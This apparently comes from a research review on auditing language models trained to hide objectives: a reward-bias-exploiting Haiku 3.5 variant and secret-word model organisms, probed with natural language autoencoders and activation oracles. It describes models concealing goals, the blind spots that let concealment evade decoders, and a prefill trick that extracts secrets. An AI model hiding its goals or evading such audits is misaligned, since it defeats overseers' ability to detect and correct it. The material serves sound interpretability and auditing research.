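Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to audit a similar reward-seeking model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's creators had first trained it on text that included synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

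The autoencoder's verbalizer revealed the objective even though it started as a copy of the model trained to conceal it and was then trained only on generic text. The researchers tested it on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe, using the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Mentions of reward-model bias generally became more common as the verbalizer trained, apart from an unexplained spike around the midpoint.

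The full audit used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original experiment with this kind of model. To win, the agent had to establish that the subject knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Finding the habits was not enough. The researchers varied the agent's tools:

| What the agent could search | Effect of adding the autoencoder |
|---|---|
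| No training data | Agents could identify the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| The first-stage training text, including the synthetic documents | No benefit, because searching for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately |
| All the training data | Higher win rate |

Agents that succeeded without access to the training data typically first got the subject to display a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. They then read descriptions of the activations across the response and found some that described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help in any of these settings. It had features for individual biases but none for the idea connecting them.

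The introspection adapter listed many habits but not the goal, while the natural language autoencoder revealed the goal but didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. This may partly reflect differences between the two subjects, which come from different base models. But the choice of layer mattered even within the Haiku experiment, where decoders at a later layer often mentioned particular biases without connecting them to reward models.

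### Whether inherited knowledge helped

The verbalizer's starting weights already contained information about the fictional study. Its descriptions may therefore have mentioned reward-model bias because the subject's activation encoded it. Or the activation may have encoded only that the subject was an assistant writing a recipe with chocolate, and the verbalizer may have added the bias from information in its own weights.

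The results at the later layer count against the second explanation. The decoders for that layer recognized individual biases but did not connect them to reward models. They presumably started from the same weights and so had the same memory, which means they should have been able to make the connection if memory were enough. Earlier research had also found reward-model features near the middle of this type of model but not at later layers. Both findings suggest that the disclosure depended on information in the activation.

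But the verbalizer may still have needed its memory to put that information into words. Two additional decoder tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Verbalizer starts from | Activations come from | What a mention of reward-model bias would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The concealing model | The original Haiku 3.5 | The verbalizer is reporting its own memory |
| The original Haiku 3.5 | The concealing model | The verbalizer can read the objective without having inherited it |

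The scoring doesn't distinguish between these sources. An earlier grading rubric underrated good reports based on evidence from the subject's internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule to give credit when an agent used such evidence to establish the subject's awareness. Under this rule, an agent could win using a description that came partly from the verbalizer's memory.

The difference may not matter much for this audit, because the verbalizer inherited its memory from the subject. A mention of the study therefore reveals something about the subject's training, whatever the source of the mention.

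### Secret words and decoders from before the secret

Models that give clues to a secret word without saying it, like those of Bersia and Gaintseva, are a simpler type of model organism. They are useful for testing decoders initialized from the original model, because neither the decoder's weights nor its training contains the secret.

Karvonen and colleagues applied activation oracles trained on the original Gemma-2-9B-IT to 20 versions of it fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They collected activations from prompts that asked for the word but didn't contain it, then asked the oracles to name it. The oracles were right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. About 90% of the models' fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, which should have made the secret less conspicuous in the activations.

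The oracles also performed well on a task slightly more like the vault. A version of Llama-3.3-70B received hidden instructions in its prompt and followed them without revealing them. The secret could therefore differ from one conversation to the next, and it was written in base64, a code that looks like random characters to a person. The oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. A copied decoder could in principle recover the coded text and decode it by itself, so this task doesn't fully rule out text inversion.

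The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but the best black-box method did better on the third. The strongest black-box method was to begin a user message with words like "The secret is" and let the model complete it. The models had learned to withhold the secret when writing as the assistant, but apparently not when writing as the user.

Natural language autoencoders trained on an original model can also describe its fine-tuned versions. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this using released autoencoders for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The test covered 12 fine-tuned versions of these models, each of which concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Across these versions, the descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions.

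The study has a strong control for text inversion. For each original model, the researchers gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained any version's word. Where the text was identical, descriptions named the version's own word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. A decoder that only recovered the text would have produced the same descriptions for all three. The decoder's memory can't explain the difference either, because the same unchanged decoder read every version.

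This is among the best evidence that a decoder can report something the subject conceals, but the researchers already knew which word to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice it among many false claims, and most descriptions wouldn't contain it.

### How much fine-tuning a decoder can tolerate

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well autoencoders trained on an original model can read its fine-tuned versions, using 20 secret-word versions of each of the same four models. They define the activation shift as

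shift = (mean squared difference between the fine-tuned and original activations) / (variance of the original activations)

A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as activations normally differ between ordinary prompts. The table gives the typical shift on prompts that ask for the secret, and the average change in the fraction of variance the autoencoder explains.

| Original model | Shift on secret-word prompts | Change in variance explained, secret-word prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
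|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The autoencoders for the three smaller models transferred with little or no loss. The Llama autoencoder started from a higher score but got considerably worse on the secret-word prompts, where fine-tuning had changed the activations most. Heavier training made the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which developers had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

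A copy of the model from before it learned to conceal something may therefore be of little use if the model changed a lot at the same time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their results, because realistic post-training changes a model in far more ways than their fine-tunes do.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried describing only what fine-tuning had changed. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. This usually revealed the secret word at one or more positions, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. The strongest signals were in the fixed text before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything.

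For most models, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the model's own secret word much more often than other models' words. The main exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the verbalizer mentioned for nearly every model. Without comparing descriptions across models, an auditor could easily have mistaken the verbalizer's general tendency to mention these words for evidence of the subject model's secret.

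The method requires an original model that doesn't have the secret, since subtracting two models with the same secret would tend to cancel it out. It also did less well on broader behaviours. The researchers audited three models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or promote extreme sports, and graded the audits from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
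| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Black-box agent | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines an untrained decoder with steering, which adds the difference to a model's activations to exaggerate its effect on the text. In an earlier version of this test by Karvonen and colleagues, where half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, the lens and the oracle both averaged about 2. So reading the effects of narrow fine-tuning doesn't always require training a decoder, which is another sign that these secrets are easier to find than real ones might be.

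### Blind spots that come from decoder training

Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots in activation oracles trained on secret-keeping models. These blind spots depend on the oracle's training rather than on the subject. When a subject had two secret words, an oracle trained on a model that hid one of them tended to miss that word while still detecting the other. Removing the oracle's learned weight changes from some of its middle layers partly restored its ability to report the missed word. The introspection adapter also reported a behaviour less often when that behaviour was present throughout its training.

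Training a verbalizer on models that conceal something can also help if the training rewards disclosure. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave a verbalizer a bonus for naming the secret words of six models, then tested it on seven models with other words. For Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%. Developers can give this kind of bonus only for secrets they already know, so finding unknown secrets depends on the skill carrying over.

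The Haiku verbalizer did not completely miss the concealed information, even though it started from weights trained to conceal and was trained on the concealing model's activations. This is probably because it was rewarded for accurate reconstruction, but mentioning a secret present equally in every activation would not increase that reward.

### The missing comparison

None of these audits compared a copied decoder and an external decoder, with matched training, on the same concealing model. The decoders either shared the subject's weights or came from its original model, so the results can't show whether a decoder from another family would reveal more.

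A good experiment would need to separate concealment from ordinary reading errors. Researchers could train each decoder on the same data and test it on both the secret and comparable facts that the subject doesn't hide. For each decoder, they would then calculate

concealment gap = accuracy on ordinary facts − accuracy on the secret

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy of the concealing model scored 80% on ordinary facts and 40% on the secret, while an external decoder scored 60% and 50%. The external decoder would be less accurate on ordinary facts, but its accuracy would drop by only 10 points on the secret, compared with 40 for the copy. That pattern would suggest that the copy had inherited some concealment. If the drops were similar, using the external decoder would reduce general accuracy without any benefit in return.

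The experiment should also include a decoder copied from the model before it was trained to conceal the secret, to show whether using a different model family adds any protection. All the decoders should train on activations from models without the secret, to avoid creating blind spots. The secret should be something every decoder can already put into words. Otherwise, the decoder copied from the concealing model would have an advantage from its memory.

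The table shows which combinations researchers have tested. The results come from different subjects and measures, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| Reporter | Where its weights came from | Had it seen the concealing weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter on AuditBench | The concealing model, plus an adapter trained on other models | It runs on them, but the adapter didn't train on them | Agents succeeded 59% of the time |
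| Introspection adapter, with the behaviour present from the start | The concealing model, plus an adapter trained on versions of it | Yes, throughout training | 8–10% of reports were correct, down from 22–26% |
| Autoencoder for the Haiku 3.5 variant | A copy of the concealing model | Yes, it started from them | Agents identified the root cause without training data |
| Autoencoders of Torrielli and colleagues | Copies of the original models | No | Named the secret word at 14–27% of positions |
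| Autoencoders of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, given activation differences | Copies of the original models | No | Named the secret word for most subjects at some position |
| Activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues | Copies of the original models | No | Named the secret word 21% of the time |
| Activation oracles of Bersia and Gaintseva, trained on secret-keeping models | Copies of the original model | Not in their own weights, but they trained on the resulting activations | Often missed the secret word present during their training |
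| Matched external decoder | A different model family | No | Not tested in these audits |
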